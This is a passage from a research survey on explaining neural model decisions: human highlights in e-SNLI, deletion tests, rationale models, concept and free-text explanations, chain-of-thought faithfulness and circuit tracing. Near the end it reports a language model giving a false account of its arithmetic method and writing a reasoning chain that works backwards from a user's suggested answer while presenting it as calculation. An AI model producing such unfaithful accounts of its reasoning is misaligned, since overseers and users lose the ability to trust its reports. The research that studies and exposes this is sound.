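Many studies judge NLI highlights by their agreement with the human highlights in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues showed workers each sentence pair with its correct label and asked them to mark the essential words, then write an explanation. The rules for marking depended on the label. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that for entailment, workers could leave the hypothesis unmarked, though the instructions encouraged them to mark it.

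| Label | Words marked in the premise | Words marked in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one | optional |
| Contradiction | at least one | at least one |
| Neutral | none allowed | at least one |

The ban on premise words for neutral pairs was meant to emphasise that the hypothesis adds information, and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. It suits the collection of good explanations but is unrelated to how a model works. In the example of the two friends, a worker could mark "friends" but not "men". A highlight from a model that ignores the premise would match this perfectly. A sound model has to use the premise to determine that it does not support "friends", yet a method that marked the premise words the model used would score lower.

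The instructions also discouraged workers from marking words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. An overlap rule depends on these words, so a faithful highlight of that shortcut would agree poorly with the human one. Poor agreement would then be a useful warning about the shortcut, but it could equally mean that the attribution method had failed.

A method can also raise its agreement with human highlights by learning what people tend to mark. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), workers highlighted 18% of the words, and a large part of these were nouns, verbs and adjectives. Thorne and colleagues trained a network on the human highlights, and it agreed with them slightly better than LIME did. But it tended to mark common words such as "man", "woman" and "dog" instead of the words that decided the label for the particular pair. People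 had also marked 20% of the premise words that the team's basic attention method marked. Marking every word in the premise would have given 18.5%.

The human highlights were not meant to stand alone as explanations. Camburu and colleagues required each written explanation to include words that the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation has to state the link between the highlighted words. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the highlights a side product of collecting the written explanations and concludes that they "cannot be regarded as explanations". Tan reaches a similar conclusion about evidence in general.

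### Words, word pairs and phrases compared

If NLI depends on relations, highlights that mark relations should do better than highlights of single words. Sun and colleagues tested this in their 2024 comparison. They fine-tuned BERT and BART on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with evidence. For each model and dataset, they used Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients to compute single-word, word-pair and span-pair highlights, which let them compare the three types of highlight in twelve cases.

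A span pair contains more words than a single-word highlight, which would distort any deletion test. Sun and colleagues therefore added single words or word pairs until every type of highlight covered the same number of words. They then masked either those words or all the others and counted how often the label changed.

Single words were the most comprehensive form in seven of the twelve cases and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, probably because they include neighbouring words that the model did not need. They were the most sufficient form in seven cases, and the extra words seem to help when the model sees only the highlight. On FEVER, however, word pairs and span pairs had trouble beating random choices on sufficiency, perhaps because its texts are longer.

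The comparison with human highlights is harder to interpret. The table shows average precision out of 100 for BERT on SNLI. The score is higher when a method ranks the human choices first. The upper rows measure only whether the right words appear, while the lower rows measure whether the method links the right words or phrases with each other.

| What the test compares | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
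|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, from single-word highlights | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Words, from word pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Words, from span pairs | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Links, from word pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Links, from span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |

For single words, random choices scored 76.3, better than two of the three methods, so a score in the high seventies is very little evidence that a method works. The links between spans separate the methods much better. Span pairs chosen using attention scored 57.4 and random pairs scored 33.8, while pairs chosen using Shapley values scored lower than random ones.

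Sun and colleagues also measured how much the highlights helped a second neural network predict the first one's outputs. They put markers around the highlighted words and trained the second network on the marked texts. Span pairs helped most in nine of the twelve cases, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point accuracy measure (F1). This supports the idea that phrases carry useful information about a model's behaviour. But a network can learn statistical patterns in the markings from many examples, and a person reading a few highlights may learn much less from them.

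Overall, marking relations improves NLI highlights, though no form was best on every test.

### Did the model use the passage?

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether highlights show if an answer came from a supplied document or from the model's training. It uses tests designed so that the answer itself shows which source the model used.

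One example asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model would answer "Newport" from its training, but the supplied passage places the club in Ankara, so if it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Other versions supply a passage about an unrelated organisation, or two passages with different answers. The researchers ran these tests on four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network).

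They compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and attention with their own method, MechLight. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights. MechLight finds the head that most strongly favours the model's answer over the rival answer, then highlights the words that head weighted most.

The researchers measured how much the five highest highlight scores reduced the uncertainty about the answer's source, on a scale from 0% (no information) to 100% (certainty). With a single contradicting passage, the reduction was typically about 20% for occlusion, 17% for MechLight, and 9% for Integrated Gradients and attention. With two passages, it was about 25% for MechLight and 18% for occlusion. Even the best methods therefore gave some information about the source but could not identify it reliably.

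The problems were worse with longer texts. With two long passages, occlusion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias, so it came mainly from position, not content. The researchers could not determine whether the models themselves are sensitive to position or the attribution methods create the effect.

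The methods often missed the answer word too, even when the model had copied it from the passage. The researchers inspected 50 failures from each dataset. In short passages, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words like "The". In long ones, they fell on names next to the answer. Some marked the question words "What" or "Who", which don't show where the answer came from.

Integrated Gradients and attention had both scored well on deletion tests, so their poor results surprised Sun and colleagues. Deletion tests are still somewhat useful as a guide, since occlusion usually does well on them and also did comparatively well here.

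The design works only when the passage contradicts what the model learned, and in that case an attentive user could often identify the source by looking for the answer in the passage. A highlight would be more valuable when the passage agrees with what the model learned, but then there is no known correct answer to test the highlight against. MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance, which the experiment provides but a user may not have.

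### The dispute over attention

Whether attention weights count as an explanation has been controversial since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Critics point out that different weights can give nearly the same prediction. They also note that a model has already mixed information from many words by the time it computes the weights, so a high weight on one position need not mean that the word there mattered. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing is the likely cause of attention's poor faithfulness. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that finding alternative weights does not prove that the model's actual weights explain nothing. The newer results give some support to each side. Attention from the last layer was nearly useless for identifying the source of an answer, yet MechLight, which also displays attention weights but chooses the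 head more carefully, did best overall. Sun and colleagues still warn that such weights do not guarantee a causal effect, so highlights based on attention need to be tested separately for each model and purpose.

### What counts as the output of a generative model

A generative model might answer the NLI question with "The sentences contradict each other". The first token, "The", would probably begin the answer whatever the label was, so a highlight computed for that token would explain why the sentence starts with "The". To explain the label, someone has to choose "contradict" as the token to explain.

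Sun and colleagues used the first token of the answer, which was reasonable for one-word answers such as "Ankara", but they acknowledge that this is noisy for longer ones. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used the label word for classification. For longer answers, they ran their test at every fifth generated token and averaged the results. Each time, they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after they altered the input, so the test also detects changes in the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose. Averaging over the whole answer represents long answers better, but it can hide the result for the one token that a user cares about.

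### Repairing the deletion test

Huang and Chan mainly examine a flaw in a gentler kind of deletion test. This test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than deleting the top words outright. For example, a word that scores 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten. If the model's output stays close to the original, the attribution method gets a good sufficiency score.

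The flaw is that a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scoring kept 80 words on average, while most established methods kept about 20 or fewer. Random scoring got a better sufficiency score than every established method in the comparison because it left the model more text.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

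(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so it keeps 1.6 of them on average. Comparing it with other methods at π = 0.25 requires α = 2, which squares the scores to 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 1, so the method now keeps one of the four words on average. The ranking of the words stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

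Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Random scores now came last on average for sufficiency, as they should. The results for comprehensiveness were less reassuring. For Mistral, the best method averaged 0.520 and random scores 0.499, and two gradient methods did worse than random. The best method for both models was Huang and Chan's own, which combines gradients with attention.

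The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the altered texts are still unnatural. The test replaces a removed word's embedding with zeros, which the model would not encounter in ordinary use. Huang and Chan list this as a remaining limitation.

Huang and Chan's most troubling result for highlights is that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. People usually read much shorter highlights, and Huang and Chan's own illustrations mark the top 10% of the words. They do not know whether the models need that much context to do the task at all, or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

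## Models that must decide from their own highlights

Deletion tests and planted shortcuts check a highlight after a method has produced it, and they often leave doubt about whether the model used the marked words. Select-then-predict models avoid much of this doubt by giving only the highlighted input to the part that makes the prediction. This is the strongest answer to doubts about faithfulness, because we know which words that part could use.

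### Select, then predict

In a select-then-predict model, a selector s takes the full input x and returns a mask h, which has a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. A predictor p then computes the output from the kept words:

h = s(x)

output = p(h ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each word's numbers by its mask value, so the numbers for dropped words become 0. In the NLI example, the mask might be 1 for "sleeping" and "running" and 0 for the other nine words.

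Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design and tested it on beer reviews. They trained both parts together, without any human highlights, to minimise this cost for a review with rating y:

cost = (p(h ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

The three terms penalise wrong predictions, long highlights and scattered highlights. The NLI mask above has two marked words and three switches between 0 and 1. When the model predicted ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model. This result concerns plausibility. The model's design ensures that the predictor uses only the selected words.

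Training is difficult because each word is either kept or dropped, so there is no gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues sampled random highlights and made those with lower loss more probable. But *What to Learn, and How* (2021) notes that selectors trained together with predictors often end up marking everything or nothing. According to *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), the selector needs guidance from the predictor while the predictor is still learning from the selector's choices. That paper improves accuracy through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov introduced another approach, HardKuma, in 2019. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) explains that HardKuma draws the mask values in a way that lets gradients pass through.

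Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Compute attribution scores for it, and keep the top-scoring words or the top-scoring passage of each text.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The scores in step 2 need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the new classifier makes the final predictions. Jain and colleagues therefore call the extracts "faithful by construction".

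### A label hidden in the pattern

The predictor can detect how many words are highlighted and where they stood in the text, as well as which words they are. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that marks the first word of a text if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count them. The highlight is faithful, since the predictor used nothing else, but its words have no connection with the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation.

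Joint training can favour such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input parts as labels, the optimal solution under the training objective marks at most one part. With ten digits and 784 pixels, for instance, a selector can reserve one pixel for each digit.

Jethani and colleagues found such a code in L2X, an established method that trains both parts together. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The researchers then trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels, so that the pattern of visible pixels contained no information about the digit. On L2X's single pixels, the evaluator's accuracy was only 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The evaluator was usually trained with about half of each image visible,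 so it may underrate very small highlights, but one pixel can hardly identify a digit.

Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random parts of the input, which prevents it from learning the selector's code. REAL-X's accuracy on digits was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. FRESH is less strict. Its training doesn't reward a code, but its predictor still learns from the selector's highlights and can pick up any pattern that happens to occur with a label.

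Joint training can also produce highlights that leave out an input that determines which other inputs matter. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales on cold days and on iced drink sales on warm days. The temperature always matters, but if the selector leaves it out of the highlight on warm days only, the predictor can treat its absence as a sign of warmth. In artificial data where a switching input like this split the cases evenly, INVASE, another jointly trained method, highlighted it only about 51% of the time. NLI may contain a similar switch, because whether two sentences describe the same man determines whether their verbs conflict.

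Ellinson and colleagues replace dropped values with random draws from the data instead of a fixed blank, and their method typically marked the switch in every case. But the method mixes each real value with a random one and counts an input as important if more than half of the real value remains. The predictor can therefore receive part of the value of an input that the highlight leaves out, which weakens the original guarantee.

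Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden patterns in text models by training a network to predict each model's output from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, with a dash where training failed.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' method | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
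| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

In a second test, they used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters and characters such as commas and dashes. They compared this with using the same counts from the full text.

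| Dataset | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

Selection made these superficial counts somewhat more informative about the output. Neither table proves that the predictors used the patterns, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. The masks could reveal the label simply because of where the relevant text falls, for example if unhappy reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end. A mask also shows how long the text is, and the chance levels are too low if a model outputs some labels more often than others. The results show only that the pattern contains information about the label. The one-pixel digits are stronger evidence because their marked content could not have supported the prediction.

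### A selector that settles the label first

The highlighted words can mislead even when the predictor uses their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. Suppose that "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed", and that developers trained the selector to imitate human highlights. The selector then chooses the negative label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, because people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason.

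The predictor outputs "negative" because, during training, it received "disappointed" only when the selector had already chosen that label. The highlight is faithful to the predictor, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output. A user would think the model had misread one word and would miss its bias against Iran.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Their example is a thought experiment, and they do not measure how often trained models behave this way. Training the predictor on random parts of the text would make the problem less likely, because "disappointed" would no longer signal the selector's choice. The problem could still occur, since the word itself suggests a negative review.

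In another of their examples, a long review both praises and criticises a plastic book holder. The selector passes on only the word "nice", and the predictor outputs "positive". The predictor's step is easy to follow, but the difficult step, weighing praise against complaints, happened in the selector. A customer cannot tell from the highlight whether the holder's sturdiness affected the output. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* concludes more generally that if people cannot interpret the selector, it is unclear what about the model they can interpret.

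Discarding most of the text also reduces accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the error rates of the three kinds of model with those of similar models that classify the full text. Across 25 comparisons on nine datasets, error rates rose by 0% to 199%, with a median of 20%. A 20% increase would turn an error rate of 10% into 12%. The underlying networks varied, so these figures do not show which training method is best. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a short extract may not be a suitable basis for NLI decisions.

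### Summary or evidence?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between what a model does and what people think it is doing. They borrow two terms from social psychology: causal attribution, which identifies the steps that led to a decision, and social attribution, which is the intention people read into those steps. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions even to moving geometric shapes.

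With a select-then-predict model, the causal attribution is accurate, because the selector did pick these words and the predictor did receive nothing else. The trouble comes from the purpose that a reader attributes to the selection. A reader may take the highlight as a summary, which condenses the text before anyone has reached a decision, or as evidence, which supports a decision already made. The two readings carry different assumptions:

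| What a reader may assume about the marked text | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | yes |
| The model selected it after deciding | | yes |
| It is sufficient for the decision | yes | yes |
| The model selected it before deciding | yes | |
| The model selected it without regard to the decision | yes | |
| It contains all the information behind the decision | yes | |

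According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a select-then-predict model does not guarantee that its highlight is evidence for an earlier decision, a neutral summary, or sufficient for the prediction. If the model works as intended, it selects the highlight before predicting, so the highlight is not evidence for an earlier decision. If the selector has already determined the label, the highlight is not a neutral summary. Their claim is too strong for sufficiency in the narrow sense, because the predictor does reach its output from the highlighted text alone. But that text may be sufficient only for a predictor that has learned what this selector's choices signal, and not for a person reading the same words.

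They do not think more convincing highlights would solve the problem. People who consult an explanation want to understand the decision, and a highlight designed to persuade them can make a wrong decision look reasonable.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order so that a highlight can serve as evidence:

1. **Predict:** compute the label y = p(x) from the full text.
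2. **Select:** choose a highlight h.
3. **Verify:** accept h only if p(h ⊙ x) = y.

*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes this approach as building up the highlight until it alone produces the same prediction. This guarantees only that the same model, given just the highlighted words, outputs the same label as for the full text. The highlight cannot lower the model's accuracy or pass it a hidden label, because the model has already computed its output without the highlight.

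Verification is in effect a deletion test that every highlight must pass, so it also relies on unnatural fragments of text. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by training the predictor partly on randomly masked texts. The full text would always pass the test, and they concede that many highlights can pass and that some are not useful.

The guarantee also doesn't show that the highlighted words caused the original output. Suppose a model labels the film review "negative" because of "Iran", but also outputs "negative" when it receives only "disappointed". The highlight "disappointed" then passes verification, even though "Iran" caused the original label. Jacovi and Goldberg say that their design makes dominant selectors impossible, and the selector indeed no longer influences the label, but it can still highlight a harmless-looking word. They acknowledge that the highlight need not include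 all the evidence.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. Their method searches for a mask that preserves the label of an already trained classifier, while penalising any evidence for that label left in the unmarked text. In the film example, "Iran" would count as such evidence, so the search would tend to highlight it. The penalty does not guarantee that every highlight will include all the evidence.

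To find more informative highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg contrast the model's output with another label. The user chooses that label and marks words that seem to support it. If the model outputs that label for those words alone, a program searches for the fewest extra words that restore the original output. One model misclassified a business article about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, it output "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. This shows a developer which words changed the output, but not why.

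### Built-in highlights for images

In image models, the predictor can still receive information from patches that are blanked out at a late stage. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between them, so by the last layer, the numbers for a dog's head may also contain information about the lawn. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the mask from the beginning. The first stage of its model, iFAM, processes the whole image and selects patches. The second stage blocks all attention to and from the other patches, so no information from them can enter the prediction.

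On photographs of 200 bird species with misleading backgrounds, iFAM reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for a version without the second stage. A strong transformer that used the full image reached 68.4%, although it did slightly better than iFAM on ordinary photographs (91.6% against 90.1%). A built-in highlight can therefore improve accuracy when the discarded input is misleading.

The design removes doubt about whether the second stage used information from outside the highlight. It does not explain why the first stage selected those regions, because that stage still sees the background. In a test on images of cats and dogs, one of the regions the model learned to select captured indoor surroundings, which were associated with cats in the training data. Aniraj and colleagues could see this in the masks, and excluding the region raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from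 78.8% to 81.7%. The highlight revealed this cue because it was in the background, but it would not have shown whether the model recognised a dog by its ears or its fur.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, address a different omission: how much each patch contributed. Their Hindered Transformer (HiT) processes patches separately and lets only a summary token collect information from them. The score for a class, before the model converts it into a probability, is then an exact sum:

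score(class) = Σ over patches Σ over layers of contribution(patch, layer, class)

The map needs no baseline, and it can show whether a patch counted for or against the class. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as reasonable. But, as with word scores in text transformers, the contributions do not predict the effect of removing a part, because removing the dog's tail would change the attention weight of the dog's head. The model also merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers, and the map divides their joint contribution equally among them.

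### Built-in attribution in a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with built-in attribution. The model can trace any group of tokens it generates to words in the input, human-understandable concepts, and training data.

The model learned to write by restoring randomly masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a familiar kind of input. This removes much of the usual objection to artificial fillers. Madsen and colleagues labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000. A layer just before the output expresses each token's score as an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a part for information that the library doesn't cover.

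This goes further than a highlight, because a concept can identify what the model represented, not just a location in the input. If the model had a concept for contradiction, for example, the sum would show how much it contributed to the word "contradict", but not how the earlier layers detected the contradiction. The loss in performance appears moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

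### What the predictor does with its words

Even a flawless built-in highlight doesn't show how the model reaches its answer. An NLI predictor that provably receives only "sleeping" and "running" could reach "contradiction" by looking the pair up in the verb table or by checking whether the two actions are compatible. The highlight also doesn't show whether the model checked that the two sentences describe the same man. Only the selector could have checked this, because the predictor never received that information, and the highlight doesn't explain how the selector works.

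## Do step-by-step accounts fill the gap?

Four other kinds of explanation are meant to show what a model did with the words or patches it used. The table illustrates each with an invented entry for the running example.

| Kind of explanation | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Highlight | "sleeping", "running" |
| Named concept | incompatible activities |
| Free-text rationale | A man cannot sleep and run at the same time. |
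| Written chain of reasoning | Both sentences describe the same man. He is asleep. Someone who is asleep is not running. The label is "contradiction". |
| Traced computation | Internal features for "asleep" and "running" activate a feature for "incompatible", which raises the probability of "contradiction". |

If the model used the verb table, the highlight would still be correct, but the rationale, the chain and the trace would all be false.

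### Naming what is in the patch

A concept explanation attaches a name, such as "yellow beak", to part of an image. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, do this automatically for image classifiers:

1. Generate a list of visual attributes for each class.
2. Use a separate model to find each attribute in photographs.
3. Average the classifier's internal representations of image parts that show the attribute, and subtract the average for parts that show other attributes. The result is a direction that stands for the concept inside the classifier.
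4. In a new image, find the regions that match this direction, blank them out and measure the relative fall in the probability p of the class.

weight of concept k = (p(x) − p(x without the regions of k)) / p(x)

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.48, for instance, "yellow beak" gets a weight of 0.4.

The name adds information, but the weight comes from occlusion, so the weight would be the same if the classifier used only the beak's shape and ignored its colour. Elisha and colleagues therefore also compare the concept's direction with the gradient of the class score. If the two point the same way, strengthening the concept inside the network should raise the score. This tests the representation itself, although a direction computed from examples of yellow beaks may still mix "yellow" with "beak".

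The choice of concepts can also hide a shortcut. The method keeps attributes that occur often in a class and cover the object well, so it favours a husky's blue eyes over the snow behind it. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts aligned with human ones may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. But the classifier could still use the snow even if the explanation left it out.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows the cue instead of naming it. The method starts from a photograph and gradually alters it to strengthen a chosen output:

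maximise f(z) − λ‖g(z) − g(x)‖

Here x is the original photograph, z is the altered one, f is the chosen output and g is the network's response at an intermediate layer. The second term keeps the network's processing of the altered photograph close to its processing of the original, and λ sets the strength of this constraint. A photograph of an iguana raises the scores of several classes, and the altered versions exaggerate the features that raise each class's score.

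The researchers checked whether the network processes the altered images normally by correlating its internal responses to them with its responses to natural images of the same class. On average, the altered images matched the natural ones even better than the natural ones matched each other. The altered images can still mislead, however. Strengthening "schoolbus", one of the classes that the iguana photograph suppressed most, changed the image a great deal, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The proposed remedy is to show the changes only where an attribution map indicates that the original image mattered, which makes the more detailed explanation depend on a highlight for its accuracy.

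### When another model supplies the words

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn concept maps into sentences. In its main example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a lizard "American chameleon" with 86.11% confidence. An existing attribution method finds the five most relevant filters in one layer and collects the images that activate each filter most. GPT-4o names what those images have in common, relates each name to the marked part of the photograph, and writes a summary. The summary assigns 40.62% of the relevance to "lizards" and 21.29% to "elongated green leaves or stems", which it describes as the animal's natural habitat.

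The percentages and maps come from the classifier, but the names and the remark about habitat come from GPT-4o. In the cheeseburger example, one relevant filter responded most strongly to matchsticks and other parallel wooden sticks, and its map marked the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries are commonly served with cheeseburgers. That is true, but the filter may respond to any row of sticks. Replacing the fries with matchsticks and measuring the score again would help distinguish between the two explanations.

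Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the quality and helpfulness of the texts for eight images. Such ratings can show that a text is clear and fits the maps, but the volunteers could not know whether the classifier associates fries with burgers.

### Free-text rationales

A language model can also write a rationale for its own answer. In NLI, the rationale can state the relation that a highlight omits. But the process that generates a convincing rationale may differ from the process that chose the label.

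Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2023. They insert a word that changes the model's label, then check whether the new rationale mentions it. Suppose a model labels the premise "A man is sitting on a bench" and the hypothesis "A man is outdoors" as neutral, but switches to entailment when the premise says "sunny bench". If the new rationale is "Benches are usually outdoors", it omits the word that changed the label. A rationale that mentions "sunny" passes even if it misdescribes how the model used the word, so the test is better at exposing omissions than at confirming explanations.

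Rationales for answers about images can also contain false details. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must say what time of day a photograph shows. The right answer is "afternoon", but the model answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The rationale never states what time the clock shows. Three existing measures of explanation quality scored it between 0.88 and 1.00 out of 1.

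He and colleagues propose two further scores. For visual fidelity, one model turns the rationale into yes-or-no questions about the image, and another model answers them while looking at it. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the photograph with the clock. For contrastiveness, they hide any mention of the possible answers and use an NLI model to measure how strongly the rest of the text supports each one:

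contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers

The text supported "noon" at 0.98 and "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57.

The product of the two scores distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense, averaging 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, the difference was only 0.06. He and colleagues designed these scores to help people decide when to believe an answer, not to measure faithfulness. A rationale that correctly reads the clock as three could score highly even if the model answered "afternoon" only because most of its training photographs were taken in the afternoon.

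### Written chains of reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before it gives the answer. The steps can influence the answer because the model receives them as input when generating it, whereas a rationale written afterwards cannot.

Researchers can test this influence by cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the steps as written. Sun distinguishes contextual tests, which work on the text, from parametric tests, which check whether the chain matches what the model's weights encode. In a parametric test, researchers might alter the weights to remove the information in one step, then see whether the answer changes. Sun's thesis also includes a framework for testing how reliable such measures are, since a poor measure could give an unfaithful chain a high score.

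A chain can influence the answer and still leave out one of the answer's causes. In the running example, "He is asleep" may lead the model to "contradiction", but the model may have written that step only because "sleeping" usually appears with this label in its training data. Altering the chain would not reveal this, so researchers have to change the input or examine the network's internal computation to find out what happened before the model wrote anything.

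### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces such computations in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

A good highlight would mark "Dallas" and "capital". It would look the same whether the model first inferred that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a similar sentence. "Texas" does not appear in the prompt, so no highlight can mark it.

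To find the intermediate steps, the researchers built a replacement model using the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. This model replaces the original model's neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the method draws a graph of how the active features affect each other and the output. The researchers then remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

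In the graph for this prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the "Texas" and capital-city features make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original one:

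| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | The features that favour naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | The model outputs something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model outputs "Sacramento" |

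The California test is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. It changes only which state the model represents internally and leaves every word of the prompt in place, which a deletion test could not do, and the output changes to match the new state.

Tracing can also show when a step occurs. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". A highlight for "rabbit" could mark "grab it" as the source of the rhyme, but the trace also shows that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Changing the planned word's features affected the final word only when the researchers made the change at the line break.

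### When the model's description differs from the trace

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

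The description gives a correct procedure for adding the numbers, but the trace shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A highlight on "36" and "59" would have been true, though it would have told a user much less.

In another of their examples, the chain was written before the answer. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and mentioned that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4. According to the trace, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that would fit. In the chain, 0.8 appeared as the result of a calculation, with no mention that it came from the suggested answer. A faithful highlight on the suggested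 "4" would have pointed to the problem.

### A penalty on written reasoning

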